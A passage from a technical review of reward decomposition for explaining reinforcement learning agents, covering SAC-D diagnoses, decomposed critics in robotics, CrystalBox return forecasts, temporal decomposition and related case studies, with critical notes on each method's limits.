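They also plotted influence during a single episode of the harder Bipedal Walker. The reward for forward progress had more influence than the penalty for falling except in two situations. The penalty dominated when the robot was close to falling into a pit, until it steadied itself. It also dominated when the robot got stuck and stood still. The researchers suggest that a stuck agent may need to explore more to find a way past the obstacle.

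### A missing clock on the lander

The first of their three diagnoses came from comparing the lander's predicted component values with the returns it earned. The predictions generally matched the returns, but they all became flat near the end of an episode, which was correct for most components but wrong for the landing reward.

The simulator gives this reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations do not change in the meantime. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 points is worth about 67 when it is 40 steps away, and its value rises with each step. The agent could not predict this rise because its observations did not show how long it had been on the ground. To provide that information, the researchers added an input equal to the number of steps since the lander had stopped moving, divided by 40.

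To test the new input, they recorded 2,000 episodes with an existing policy and trained two fresh networks to predict the landing return, one with the input and one without. They compared the predictions over the last 25 steps of 200 further successful landings. With the input, the typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05 points, and the correlation with the actual return rose from 0.521 to 0.996.

This is strong evidence that the input was missing, but it doesn't show that adding it improves the agent, since the lander has little left to decide after it comes to rest. An engineer could also have noticed the mismatch by comparing total predictions with total returns, but the separate components showed immediately which reward was involved.

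### Crash values with the wrong sign

The crash component can only be zero or negative, but after the agent had learned to land, its predicted crash value tended to move back and forth across zero. The researchers corrected this in two ways. They capped the training target at zero,

y_crash = min(0, r_crash + γ Q_crash(s′, a′))

and added a penalty to the critic's loss whenever it predicted a positive value. The predictions then stayed negative. The agent did not learn to land any better, but its crash values were easier to interpret.

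The published comparison uses a replay buffer of 20,000 transitions, the setting where the problem was worst, instead of the benchmark's one million. The cap leaves a crash value of −20 unchanged even if the correct value is −1, and it can make the average prediction too low because it cuts off only the positive errors.

### A falling penalty that discouraged walking

The third diagnosis concerns exploration. A robot that moves at random on the harder Bipedal Walker course falls far more often than it walks forward, so it can learn to avoid the penalty for falling by standing still before it discovers that walking earns a reward.

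The component data fitted this account. Early in training, the falling penalty had more influence than forward progress, and both the predicted and the actual returns for forward progress were close to zero. As the agent improved, forward progress came to have more influence than the falling penalty.

The researchers then started training with the falling penalty weighted at 0.01 and gradually raised the weight to 1. Over ten runs, these agents made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 updates than agents with a constant weight. Forward progress also dominated these agents' decisions from early on.

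Decomposition makes such a schedule easier to apply because changing a weight does not change the component values for a given policy. A critic with a single output would have to relearn its values after each change.

This is the best supported of the three diagnoses because the researchers used it to predict the effect of a change and then made the change. The schedule sped up early learning, though SAC-D eventually produced good policies without it. They did not test whether the schedule would also help an ordinary SAC agent.

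Anyone repeating the experiment should also check the weight's schedule. The researchers write that the weight came close to 1 after a million updates, but their formula, tanh(0.0004 × (t − 100)) after t updates, gives about 0.96 after only 5,100.

### When the critic does not train the actor

MacGlashan and colleagues list four limits. The method needs a reward with several components, they studied only weighted sums, and the predictions apply only to the current policy. Most importantly, the method works best for agents that learn action values. If an agent improves its policy from the returns it has collected, its component values are less closely connected to its choices.

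The formula for influence illustrates this limit. SAC trains its actor by following the gradient of the critic's total value with respect to the action. That gradient is the sum of the weighted component gradients, and influence measures the size of each one. A high influence therefore means that the component pushes strongly on the actor during training, even if another component pushes just as strongly the other way.

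PPO's critic predicts only state values, so it has no gradient with respect to the action from which to calculate influence. A separately trained critic of action values would supply such gradients, but they would not have been used to train the actor.

The researchers also warn that component values are the agent's estimates rather than facts about the environment. Developers who treat them as facts when making real decisions could reinforce biases or reach wrong conclusions.

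### Later critics split to improve learning

Most decomposed critics published in 2025 and 2026 are intended only to improve learning. Several of these algorithms build on SAC.

In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) trained a two-armed mobile robot to wipe a whiteboard and clear a table. The robot first learned a set of reusable movements in a rough simulation, then learned in the real world which ones to use. Each part of its critic received only the parts of the action that affect the corresponding reward. After 50 minutes of real-world practice per task, the robot succeeded in 7 to 9 of 10 trials on each of four tasks, while the best of three other methods succeeded in 0 to 4.

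These results reflect the whole system, but Hu and colleagues also isolated the effect of the split critic during the simulation stage. The robot learned more distinguishable movements with it than with a single critic. However, hiding parts of the action from a component is risky for explanation, because the test for what to hide uses only the rewards collected during a movement. If driving the base to one side now makes wiping harder afterwards, the wiping component may be unable to show it.

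Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, split the critic into one output for completing the task and another for grasping, to make learning from noisy camera images more stable. The success rate for picking up and placing an object was 80% with a tennis ball and 90% with a banana, compared with 60% for each under an earlier method. The new method also changed the actors, so the comparison does not show how much the split contributed.

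They call their design a hybrid reward architecture but define both outputs as returns under the robot's actual policy, which avoids the error in the original HRA. One of their reward components shows that a component can help learning and still be nearly useless for explaining a choice. The grasping reward is a shaping reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) plus a penalty for switching the gripper. Shaping of this form cancels in an RDX, so with accurate values, the bar for grasping would show only the switching penalty, apart from effects at the end of an episode.

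### One value per subgoal

Two other algorithms split the critic by subgoal. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to predict a separate value for each stage of a long task, such as arranging a tea set. The policy maximises a weighted sum of these values and, once trained, does not need to be told the current subgoal. The aim is again to improve learning, and the experiments help explain why splitting a critic can improve an agent.

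In one of them, the critic learned the values of all the subgoals, but the policy used only the value of the last. The agent still did much better on several long kitchen tasks than one whose critic had learned only the value of the final goal. In another, the researchers added up the subgoal rewards and trained a critic with a single output on the total. This is equivalent in theory if the weights are fixed, but the agent failed to learn the harder tasks. Both results support MacGlashan and colleagues' suggestion that predicting several components gives the shared network better features.

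The first experiment also shows why a decomposed critic does not automatically explain its agent's actions. The values for the earlier subgoals shaped the network's features but did not directly enter the policy's objective, so presenting them as reasons for an action would be misleading.

Saxena and colleagues also tested a setup in which the critic does choose the actions. A fixed policy, trained to imitate demonstrations, proposed four short action sequences, and the critic picked the one with the highest value. This raised the success rate from 23% to 55% on the tea task and from 32% to 77% on a tool-hanging task. A critic trained only on the final goal reached 23% and 44%. Here an RDX could compare the chosen sequence with each of the other three, and its bars would add up to the difference in value that decided the choice.

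In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) also aim to improve learning. During training, a planner supplies a list of intermediate goals, and the critic predicts a value for one goal at a time. The actor sees only the final goal and maximises the sum of the values. The researchers cite Juozapaitis and colleagues to justify summing the values, and prove that the sum is valid in their own case, where each goal stops giving reward once the agent reaches it. The number of components can therefore vary with the length of the plan.

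Over 30 runs on each of five tasks, their method had the best average success rate. But on two walking and hopping tasks, an agent whose single total reward included rewards for progress along the plan did slightly better.

### Decomposed critics in PPO

Developers of walking robots use split PPO critics mainly to balance competing rewards. Munn and colleagues report that their full method improved on ordinary PPO by an average of 4.6% across 13 robot tasks. The gains were larger on tasks whose reward components conflicted more.

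Three recent designs split the critic to support learning. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses separate critics for walking, arm movement and step timing in a legged robot with an arm. *APEX* (2025) separates completing a task from imitating a movement style. Both rescale each reward group's advantages separately before adding them, which changes the trade-off between the groups. The critics still estimate expected returns, but the policy no longer learns to maximise the plain sum of those returns. *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026) also has three critic outputs and combines their advantages with chosen weights.

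*DriveZero* is a partial exception because it mentions diagnostics as well as training. It multiplies the six driving scores and splits the product among six of the critic's eight outputs, using a fixed rule based on how far each score falls short. The parts add up to the reward, but a different rule would give different parts, so a diagnostic chart would partly reflect the choice of rule.

### Splitting the actor as well

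Capone, Falorsi and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation*, split both the actor and the critic. They write the action value and the action as two sums with the same coefficients:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ_k G_k(s, g) φ_k(s, a)

μ(s, g) = Σ_k G_k(s, g) Y_k(s)

Here g is the goal, each φ_k is a learned value function, and each Y_k is a learned basic action. The main purpose is to let an agent adapt quickly to new goals, but the researchers also claim that the coefficients are interpretable. They trained Ant to walk in eight directions and found that changing the coefficients by hand altered its direction and speed in a regular way.

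Unlike the component values in SAC-D, these coefficients directly help produce the action. But the network learns the parts itself, and they do not correspond to named rewards. A developer can find out that one coefficient turns the robot left, but not whether the robot turned left to save energy or to avoid a fall.

### Decomposition aimed at explanation

Only two of these recent works have explanation as their main purpose. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* adds the time at which the agent expects each component. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code of a controller's reward function so that it returns separate components, along with a short name for each.

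This could save work when a reward function is long or poorly documented. A program can check that the new components add up to the original reward, but many different splits would pass that test, so a person still has to judge whether the division and the names make sense.

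## Estimating component returns after training

Patel and colleagues designed CrystalBox for operators who have a working controller and cannot risk making it worse. To estimate component returns without changing the controller, CrystalBox runs the finished policy many times, records the return from each reward component, and trains a separate network to predict those returns.

Patel and colleagues' motivating example is a controller that chooses the quality of the next few seconds of a video stream. It chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another with a very similar history. They first tried LIME, which scores input features. For both actions in both states, LIME ranked recent transmission times, chunk sizes and the amount of buffered video highest, so an operator could not use the rankings to distinguish the two decisions. The component returns did differ. High quality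 would have led to a stalling penalty in the first state but not in the second.

### How CrystalBox works

In a streaming or network environment, the next state depends on the controller's action and on outside conditions such as the speed of the viewer's connection. Because these conditions are hard to model, developers train such controllers in simulators that replay traces, which are logs of how conditions changed over time. The simulator calculates the effect of the action and looks up the next condition in the trace. CrystalBox uses the same simulator and traces again after training:

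1. Replay the traces with the policy fixed, recording the state, the action and every component's reward at each step.
2. Begin some of the runs with an exploratory action, then let the policy choose all later actions. These runs provide data on actions that the policy would not have taken.
3. For each starting state and action, calculate the discounted return of each component, G_c = Σ_k γ^k r_c,t+k, cutting the sum off after five steps.
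4. Train a network to predict these returns. Its input is the action and the policy's embedding of the state, which is the list of numbers that the policy network's inner layers compute from the state. The predictor has some shared layers and a separate branch for each component.

Averaging many such returns from the same state and action gives the policy's component value, except for rewards beyond the cut-off. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions therefore approach the correct values. The procedure only requires running the policy, so it works for any fixed policy, including one that acts randomly or sets a continuous action. If the developer later updates the policy, the predictor needs data from new runs.

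Patel and colleagues use the embedding because it already captures important features of the state, which makes early learning less noisy. Using it requires access to the policy network's internals, so someone who can only query the policy would have to train the predictor on raw states.

After taking a sample, the researchers skip the steps that its return covers, because overlapping returns are highly correlated. They also exclude the rewards that follow an exploratory action from the returns for earlier states, because the policy would not have taken that action.

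The paper describes the training loss inconsistently. The main text gives the squared error, but in the appendix each branch predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The appendix version would suit explanation better, because an operator could see how uncertain the estimate behind each bar is.

### What it requires

CrystalBox needs a simulator, a set of traces, and frequent rewards that are each a sum of known components. According to the paper, simulators and traces are publicly available for most environments of this kind.

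The traces must also remain valid when the controller acts differently. In the researchers' model, the next network condition depends on the previous condition and not on the action. This assumption may fail on a shared connection, where other senders can slow down or speed up in response to the controller. A replayed trace would not include their reactions.

Frequent rewards matter because a predictor learns little from returns that depend on one rare event. For this reason, Patel and colleagues expect difficulties in mazes, chess and Go. The lander would also be a poor candidate, because five of its steps last a tenth of a second and hardly any recorded return would include a landing or a crash.

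The researchers justify the five-step limit by arguing that actions take effect quickly in the systems they study. If a controller lowers the video quality, for example, the viewer sees the effect one step later. A longer sum would also vary more, because it depends on more of the trace. However, with a discount factor of 0.99, the first five steps carry only about 5% of the total discount weight over an infinite horizon. The bars therefore add up to a short-term return, not the full action value. If high quality drains the buffer slowly and the video stalls on the eighth chunk, the explanation will omit the stall, which is the main drawback of choosing high quality.

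### Accuracy on two kinds of controller

Patel and colleagues tested CrystalBox on two controllers. Maguro, which has discrete actions, chooses video quality on Puffer, a public streaming platform, and was the best controller there. Its reward combines picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. Aurora, which has continuous actions, sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet, a task called congestion control. Its reward combines throughput, latency and data loss. The video traces came from Puffer's logs, and the researchers generated synthetic traces for congestion control.

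The CrystalBox paper compares its method with two others that simulate possible futures on request. Naive sampling continues from the current state with traces drawn at random from the training set. Distribution-aware sampling first groups the traces by similarity, then draws only from the group closest to the conditions observed so far.

On traces that neither the controllers nor the predictors had seen in training, CrystalBox had the lowest error for all three return components in both controllers, both for the actions the policy took and for the alternatives. Distribution-aware sampling did better than naive sampling. CrystalBox produced estimates in under 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 milliseconds for the sampling methods, so an operator could use it while the controller is running.

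The main comparison for video used only traces where stalls or drops in quality could occur. The ranking was the same across all traces, but the differences were smaller because most connections in the data were fast enough for the highest quality, which makes the outcome easy to predict. The researchers cite a Google study in which more than 93% of YouTube streams never stalled. An average over all traffic would therefore reveal little about the cases that operators most want explained.

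The researchers attribute CrystalBox's advantage to its unbiased training data. A more specific reason is that its predictor can use the recent network history in the state, which naive sampling ignores. The researchers did not compare CrystalBox with a component critic trained by an update rule such as drSARSA's, which can also evaluate a fixed policy. The results therefore show that learning beat these two forms of sampling, but not that CrystalBox's way of learning is the best.

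The error itself is hard to interpret. The exact component value Q_c is unknown, so the researchers compared each prediction with the return from a run. A single return includes luck, which even a perfect predictor cannot foresee. For a prediction Q̂_c, the expected squared error is

E[(G_c − Q̂_c)²] = Var(G_c) + (Q_c − Q̂_c)²

Suppose the stalling return is −1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise. The correct prediction, −0.05, has an expected squared error of 0.0475. A predictor that always predicts 0 has an error of 0.05, barely worse. Squared error can rank predictors on the same test data, but a low error for a rare event doesn't show that the predictor can anticipate it.

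The researchers also rescaled every component's returns to lie between 0 and 1 before measuring the errors. An error of 0.02 on this scale is 2 points for a component whose returns span 100 points, but 0.1 points for one whose returns span 5. A user has to convert an error back to the reward's original scale to find out whether it could reverse an explanation.

### Alerts for poor performance

The researchers tested the predictions of rare events more directly by turning them into alerts. For example, the system warned of a long stall when the predicted stalling return fell below −0.25. They then checked whether the actual return from the run crossed the same threshold.

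For the actions the video controller took, CrystalBox detected most quality drops and long stalls and raised few false alarms. Both sampling methods missed every long stall. They were better at detecting large changes in quality but raised more false alarms. For alternative actions, CrystalBox again detected more quality drops and stalls, although its false-positive rate was about 5% higher. In congestion control, it anticipated low throughput and high latency well for alternative actions but raised many false alarms about data loss.

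A low false-positive rate may still be too high for a rare event. If long stalls follow one state in 1,000, an alarm that catches all of them but also goes off in 1% of the other states produces about ten false alerts for every real one. An operator needs to know what share of alerts is correct, which depends on how common the event is in the operator's traffic.

Alerts are still one of the best uses of CrystalBox because they require only a forecast. A warning that the controller's next choice will probably cause a stall is useful whatever the reason for that choice.

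### Adjusting the penalty for stalling

In another application, an operator wants to know why a controller lowers video quality when conditions look good. CrystalBox predicts the component returns for lowering the quality and for keeping it at the previous level. It then labels the component with the largest absolute difference between the two as dominant.

With a weight of 100 on stalling, the stalling penalty dominated most of these decisions, which suggested that the weight was too high. With weights of 25 and 10, the controller lowered the quality less often in such states, and the stalling penalty dominated less often.

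The second of these changes is partly arithmetic, because reducing the weight from 100 to 10 shrinks every difference in the stalling component to a tenth even if the controller behaves as before. The fall in the number of quality drops is better evidence because it shows that the weight affected the controller's choices. Before settling on a lower weight, an operator would also have to check how much more often the video stalls.

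The label can also mislead because it ignores the sign of the difference. Suppose lowering the quality changes the quality component by −0.6, stalling by +0.4 and smoothness by +0.3. Lowering the quality is better by 0.1 overall, but the "dominant" component is quality, which is the reason against doing so. The MSX would correctly give stalling and smoothness as the reasons for lowering the quality.

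### Training the controller and predictor together

Patel and colleagues also tested whether training the predictor together with the controller would improve the predictions. For congestion control, they added the predictor's loss to the controller's loss, with weights from 0.01 to 0.5. At low weights, the controller performed almost as well as one trained alone, but the predictions got worse. At high weights, the controller got worse and the predictions did not improve.

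CrystalBox suggests that the predictor's target kept shifting during joint training because the policy was still changing, and component returns are noisy even for a fixed policy. This is plausible, but the experiment covered only one controller with unchanged training settings. The experiment also does not conflict with the good results of SAC-D, because SAC-D's component values replace a critic that the algorithm needs anyway, while CrystalBox's predictor was an extra task that contributed nothing to the controller's updates.

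### Can an agent's expectations be recovered afterwards?

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that no general method can determine an agent's intended outcomes after conventional training. The paper uses "intended outcome" to mean the future on which the agent's value for an action is based. If the argument applied to CrystalBox, its explanations could not be reliable.

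The proof relies on the possibility that different futures can have the same value. In the gold and treasure example, both exits are worth 10 points and staying is worth 9.9 either way. One agent may have learned this value from visits to the gold exit and another from visits to the treasure exit, yet their Q-values are identical. A method that uses only the Q-values must produce the same output for both agents, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

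This counterexample rules out a method that is correct for every agent. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, pointed out that it does not show that a correct explanation is always impossible. If every state has a unique best action, the Q-values are accurate and the environment is known, anyone can follow the greedy actions to find which future the values refer to.

As an alternative, Yau and colleagues record the missing information during training. Their agent learns a belief map H(s, a) alongside its Q-values. For every state-action pair, the map contains the discounted number of times that the agent expects to reach it after taking action a in state s. Both are updated from the same transitions with the same next action, and Yau and colleagues prove that they stay consistent:

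Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[s′, a′] R(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. Replacing R with the reward of a single component gives that component's value, so a belief map contains everything that reward decomposition provides and also shows where the rewards come from. The price is its size. A grid with 20 cells and four actions has 80 Q-values, but its belief maps contain 6,400 numbers. Yau and colleagues tested the method on blackjack, a pole-balancing task and a small taxi grid.

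CrystalBox avoids the ambiguity by running the policy instead of relying on Q-values alone, and the policy has to choose one of the exits. If it takes the gold exit, the recorded returns will consist of gold. These returns correctly show what will happen if the agent stays for one step, but they do not reveal whether the value of 9.9 came from gold or treasure. Yau and colleagues proved that this cannot be determined from Q-values alone, and new runs do not refute the proof because they answer a different question.

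The two answers can differ considerably. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, biased set of stored games. Its belief map showed that the agent expected to reach 20 whenever it drew a card on 15. Simulating the real game does not reveal this mistake, because it shows the normal range of outcomes. A developer looking for faults in what a value-based agent has learned therefore needs the agent's expectations, while an operator who wants to know whether the video will stall needs the forecast.

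It is unclear how often such a mismatch matters in practice. The same reviewer considered the blackjack example engineered and asked for realistic cases. The NeurIPS meta-review of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) also calls the mismatch a major assumption and asks for evidence that it occurs in the real world.

REINFORCE and ordinary PPO agents contain no separate estimates of component returns to recover. CrystalBox can still forecast those returns accurately, but it would be wrong to describe its forecasts as the agent's own estimates.

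### What fidelity measures

Patel and colleagues call the difference between a component's true value and its predicted value the fidelity of the explanation. In most research on explanation, fidelity means how closely a simple model reproduces the decisions of the complex model it explains, whereas CrystalBox predicts the policy's component returns, not its choices.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a framework that measures how hiding parts of the state affects the agent's action, the return it actually earns, and the return it predicts. CrystalBox estimates the actual return by component, while a decomposed critic provides the predicted return. High fidelity means that the estimated returns are close to the actual ones, but it doesn't establish what caused the action.

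A video controller could always choose medium quality, regardless of the state. In a state where high quality would cause a stall, CrystalBox would correctly predict that medium quality leads to less stalling and a higher total return. Its chart could have perfect fidelity and look just like the chart for a carefully trained controller, even though stalling had no influence on the choice. The same would be true of a controller that learned by copying another and never received a reward.

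The forecast also does not separate the purpose of an action from its side effects. Under the formal test proposed in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intended an outcome if an alternative action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose a controller chooses medium quality, which prevents a stall but makes the picture less sharp. If high quality were also guaranteed not to stall, it would be at least as good, so preventing the stall was intended. High quality would be no better if it were also guaranteed to look less sharp, so the loss of sharpness was a side effect.

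The test refers to the agent's own model of the world, which a forecast of real returns does not contain. An operator could approximate the test by changing the state so that the connection appears faster and checking whether the controller switches to high quality. The controller that always chooses medium quality would fail this check. Retraining with a different stalling weight also tests what influences the controller, which is why the change in the number of quality drops was informative.

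### Splitting returns by time

Component returns do not show when the rewards will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a chest worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 and 3.26. Splitting them by time shows where the difference comes from:

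| Direction | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | 4 steps later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The drone flies down because the coins arrive sooner, although both routes are worth 4 points before discounting.

Temporal Reward Decomposition changes the agent's own value network so that it predicts the discounted reward for each of the next N steps, plus one remainder for everything later. The first output is trained to match the reward just received, and each later output is trained to match the next state's discounted prediction for one fewer step ahead. As in drQ, every output uses the next action that is best for the total. The outputs therefore add up to the Q-value, and the agent uses their sum to choose its actions. The researchers also tried training only the sum, but the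 separate outputs then failed to converge to the right values.

This method retrains the agent. Towers and colleagues started from published DQN agents for three Atari games and trained new agents to imitate them, first on stored experience and then over four million steps of play. In one set of runs, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout (compared with 387 for the original agent), 1,444 in Space Invaders (compared with 1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (compared with 2,433). The new agents trained about 10% more slowly than ordinary DQN agents.

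The new agents thus play at least as well as the originals, and their Q-values are close to the originals'. But the explanation describes the new agent, which can choose a different action from the original in the same state even if their scores are similar. Anyone who wants to explain a past decision by the original agent should first check that the new one would have made it too.

The forecasts covered 40 steps. In Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot an alien. In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing. The agent expected a reward slightly sooner if it fired, and after that the two forecasts were the same. An RDX would show only a small advantage for firing, whereas the split by time shows that waiting only delays the reward. The researchers did not also split the rewards by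 component, but they suggest doing so in future work.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* leaves the agent unchanged and trains separate predictors for its policy. Each predictor estimates the return over a fixed number of steps, using the estimate for one step fewer:

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_h(s, a) + α [r + γ Q_h−1(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action that the policy would take in s′. Subtracting the return over h − 1 steps from the return over h steps leaves the discounted reward expected at the last of them. The same procedure can predict a reward component or the probability of an event.

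Since a′ comes from the policy being evaluated, the rest of the data can come from a different policy. In principle, an operator could therefore use logs from an older controller, without the simulator that CrystalBox needs. The table-based version of the method provably converges for any fixed policy. Ties between actions weaken the theorem for drQ, but they cause no difficulty here because the policy does not change.

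The test used a taxi that can run out of fuel and whose moves fail one time in ten because of traffic. In the forecast for 10 units of fuel, the taxi picked up its passenger after four or five steps and finished after nine or ten, usually without refuelling. In the forecast for 9 units, it refuelled first and reached the passenger at about step 18. The policy had thus learned a threshold for refuelling first between 9 and 10 units, which a single Q-value would not have shown.

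The taxi grid was small enough to calculate exact probabilities for comparison. The average squared error was below 0.0006 for every event, and the researchers conclude that the explanations are reliable. But a few predictions were badly wrong. For actions that the policy chose, the worst error in a predicted probability was between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the event. For the alternative actions that a contrastive explanation needs, it reached 0.78.

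### Letting a language model find the components

*TalkToAgent* uses a language model to rewrite a controller's reward code into separate components. It then simulates the existing policy from the chosen state and records each component at every step, without retraining the agent or training a predictor.

*TalkToAgent* tests the system on a SAC agent that controls two pumps in a set of four connected water tanks. The reward penalises the errors e₁ and e₂ in the water levels of the two lower tanks, along with abrupt changes u in the pump settings:

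r = −(100e₁² + 100e₂² + |u|²)

The three components are already visible in this formula, so a language model can split it easily. A long reward function with products and conditions would be a harder test.

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the system chose the right explanation tool for about 97% of 90 test questions. This figure measures how well the system interpreted the questions, and there is no reported accuracy for its reward splits. A second language model is supposed to check the generated code, but its published instructions mention only alternative control policies, not reward components.

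The simulations can also hold an alternative action for longer. In one comparison, the pumps stayed at fixed voltages for 200 seconds, or ten control steps, before the agent took over again. This avoids the small bars that an RDX shows when the agent can easily correct a single action. However, the result then describes ten imposed actions, so it doesn't give the component values of a single choice.

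As a last step, the system turns the charts into text. When a user asked what the agent was trying to achieve in the long run, the system answered that the agent was prioritizing the second tank and accepting more pump activity for a short time. The chart behind this answer contained only simulated rewards, which do not reveal the agent's aim.

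## Case studies on robots and other control systems

Developers can also avoid the difficulties of continuous control by redefining the agent's actions. If the agent only decides which object a robot should pick up, and a ready-made routine moves the arm, the agent can use ordinary Q-learning with decomposed values. The explanation then covers the choice of object but not the arm's movement.

### Choosing a target instead of a movement

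In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built two simulated agents with decomposed rewards. One controls a robot arm with a suction cup, and the other looks for places where an aircraft can land. Each has a single built-in routine, for picking up or landing, and decides where to carry it out. The agent receives an overhead image with colour and height, and every pixel is a possible action. The arm has 51,200 actions and the aircraft 7,056, far more than the four in Lunar Lander but still a finite number.

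A separate network for each reward component turns the image into a map with one value per pixel. The networks learn by the drQ rule, and the agent picks the pixel with the highest total across the maps.

The arm earns from 0 (red) to 1 point (purple) for an object's colour, and 1 point for shape if the object is a cube rather than a bowl. The aircraft earns 1 point for a flat landing spot and another if that spot is coloured rather than grey. A coloured slope earns neither point, so a low colour value does not always mean the spot is grey.

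In ten test runs, the arm made the best available choice 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.6% for an agent trained on the total reward. The published spreads are 0.066% and 0.059%, but these are probably fractions (6.6 and 5.9 percentage points), because each run involved only about 20 successful picks. If so, the difference between the agents is smaller than the variation between runs. Lu and colleagues take the good performance as a sign that the explanations are reliable to a certain extent, but an agent can also perform well when errors in its components cancel out.

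An RDX needs an alternative action, and here there are thousands. Lu and colleagues use the pixel with the highest value for each component, so the reader can compare the agent's choice with the best choice for colour alone and the best for shape alone. The same idea could work for continuous actions if the developer can search for each component's maximum. One of their examples has these values:

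| Pixel | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (blue cube) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Best for colour (blue cube) | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| Best for shape (red cube) | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

The agent preferred the blue cube to the red one because the blue cube's colour value was 0.540 higher and its shape value only 0.229 lower. But all three pixels belong to cubes, which earn the same shape reward, so the shape values must differ for another reason, such as a risk of failed grips or an error in the network. The red cube's colour value is also surprisingly low, because the robot could pick the blue cube next, and that reward should count unless the discount factor is close to zero. The values therefore seem to reflect little beyond the next pick.

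The researchers also gave these numbers to ChatGPT so that users could ask questions about them. Two of the differences in the prompt were wrong. The chosen pixel's shape advantage over the other blue cube appeared as −0.09 instead of +0.09, and its disadvantage against the red cube as −0.279 instead of −0.229. The published answers still gave the right reasons, but a question about the two blue cubes could have produced an explanation that said the chosen pixel was worse on both components.

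### The current subgoal as context

Small movements are often ambiguous. If several objects lie to the left of a gripper, moving left could be the start of reaching for any of them. Lu and colleagues cite Rietz and colleagues for this argument and avoid the problem by using larger actions. Rietz and colleagues kept the small movements and added the agent's current subgoal to the explanation. Saulières describes the resulting explanation as covering both the policy and single actions.

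One case study used a simulated arena of 12 by 12 metres, in which the agent moves 25 centimetres at a time in one of four directions. It must visit one location on the left and one on the right, in either order. An obstacle matters mainly on the way to the left location. The reward has two components, one for navigation and one for closeness to the obstacle. A drQ agent with neural networks learned to complete the task every time.

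The researchers placed this agent in the centre with both visits still to make. It slightly preferred moving right, and the obstacle penalties were very small. These values were consistent with an agent heading for the right-hand location, but also with one that would take a single step and then turn back towards the obstacle. When the researchers edited the state to mark the right-hand location as visited, the predicted obstacle penalties became noticeably larger, although the agent had not moved. The component values are well defined because they refer to one policy, but the reader does not know what that policy will do next.

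The solution divides the agent into two levels, both trained by Q-learning. The upper level picks one of 121 points in the arena as a goal, and the lower level has up to ten steps to reach it. The lower level's component values depend on this goal, which the reader can see. In a comparison where only the goal differed, the predicted obstacle penalty for moving right was ten times as large with one goal as with the other, even though the move led to the same place. A reader who knows the goals can see that this is because the obstacle is in the way of one of them.

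The chart does not show why the upper level chose one goal over another. The upper level's values could have been decomposed too, but in this experiment it received a single reward. The lower level looks ahead only as far as its current goal, so its bars may not reflect an obstacle just beyond it. The researchers designed the hierarchy by hand, interpreted the charts themselves and left a test with users for later.

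The lower level's predictions also kept changing drastically long after the agent's success rate had reached almost 100%. This is a problem for any explanation based on learned values, because developers often stop training once an agent performs well, when its charts may still be unreliable.

### Adding the causes of each reward

Knowing the subgoal does not tell a reader which objects in an image made the agent expect a reward or penalty. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, try to add this information. For each reward component i, a network learns a mask, which keeps some features of the state s and suppresses the rest. If xᵢ is what remains, training aims for three properties:

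- Sufficiency means that the remaining features are enough to predict the reward or choose the action. For rewards, training minimises the difference between Σᵢ R(xᵢ, a) and the reward received, where R is a learned reward model.
- Sparseness means that each mask keeps as little as possible. Training maximises H(s|xᵢ), the uncertainty about the full state that remains when only xᵢ is known. In practice, it penalises large masks.
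- Orthogonality means that different masks keep different information. Training minimises I(xᵢ; xⱼ), the amount that one set of features reveals about another.

These properties have to balance each other. A mask that keeps everything is sufficient, while masks that keep nothing are perfectly sparse and orthogonal.

The researchers also train the network to ignore features that cannot cause a reward, such as the score displayed in an Atari game. They had seen the need for this in *Gopher*, in which a farmer earns points for hitting a gopher and filling its holes. Their saliency map for the value of the hole-filling component highlighted the scoreboard, even though the score changes as a result of the reward.

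The experiments covered two versions of the method. In Q-Mask, the networks that choose the actions receive only the masked state, so anything the masks remove completely cannot influence the choice. In R-Mask, the masked state goes to a reward predictor, while the action values still depend on the full state. R-Mask therefore shows which features predict a reward, but the agent may have based its choice on other features. R-Mask also receives only the total reward and has to learn how to split it into components.

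Fidelity here means how often R-Mask's agent would make the same choice if it saw only the masked state, rather than how accurate the predicted returns are. In Gopher, the masks kept about 11% of the state and 85% of the choices stayed the same. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks kept 44%, yet a third of the choices changed. Removing the training terms for sparseness and orthogonality raised the agreement in Ms. Pac-Man to 88%, but those masks kept 93% of the state and so explained very little.

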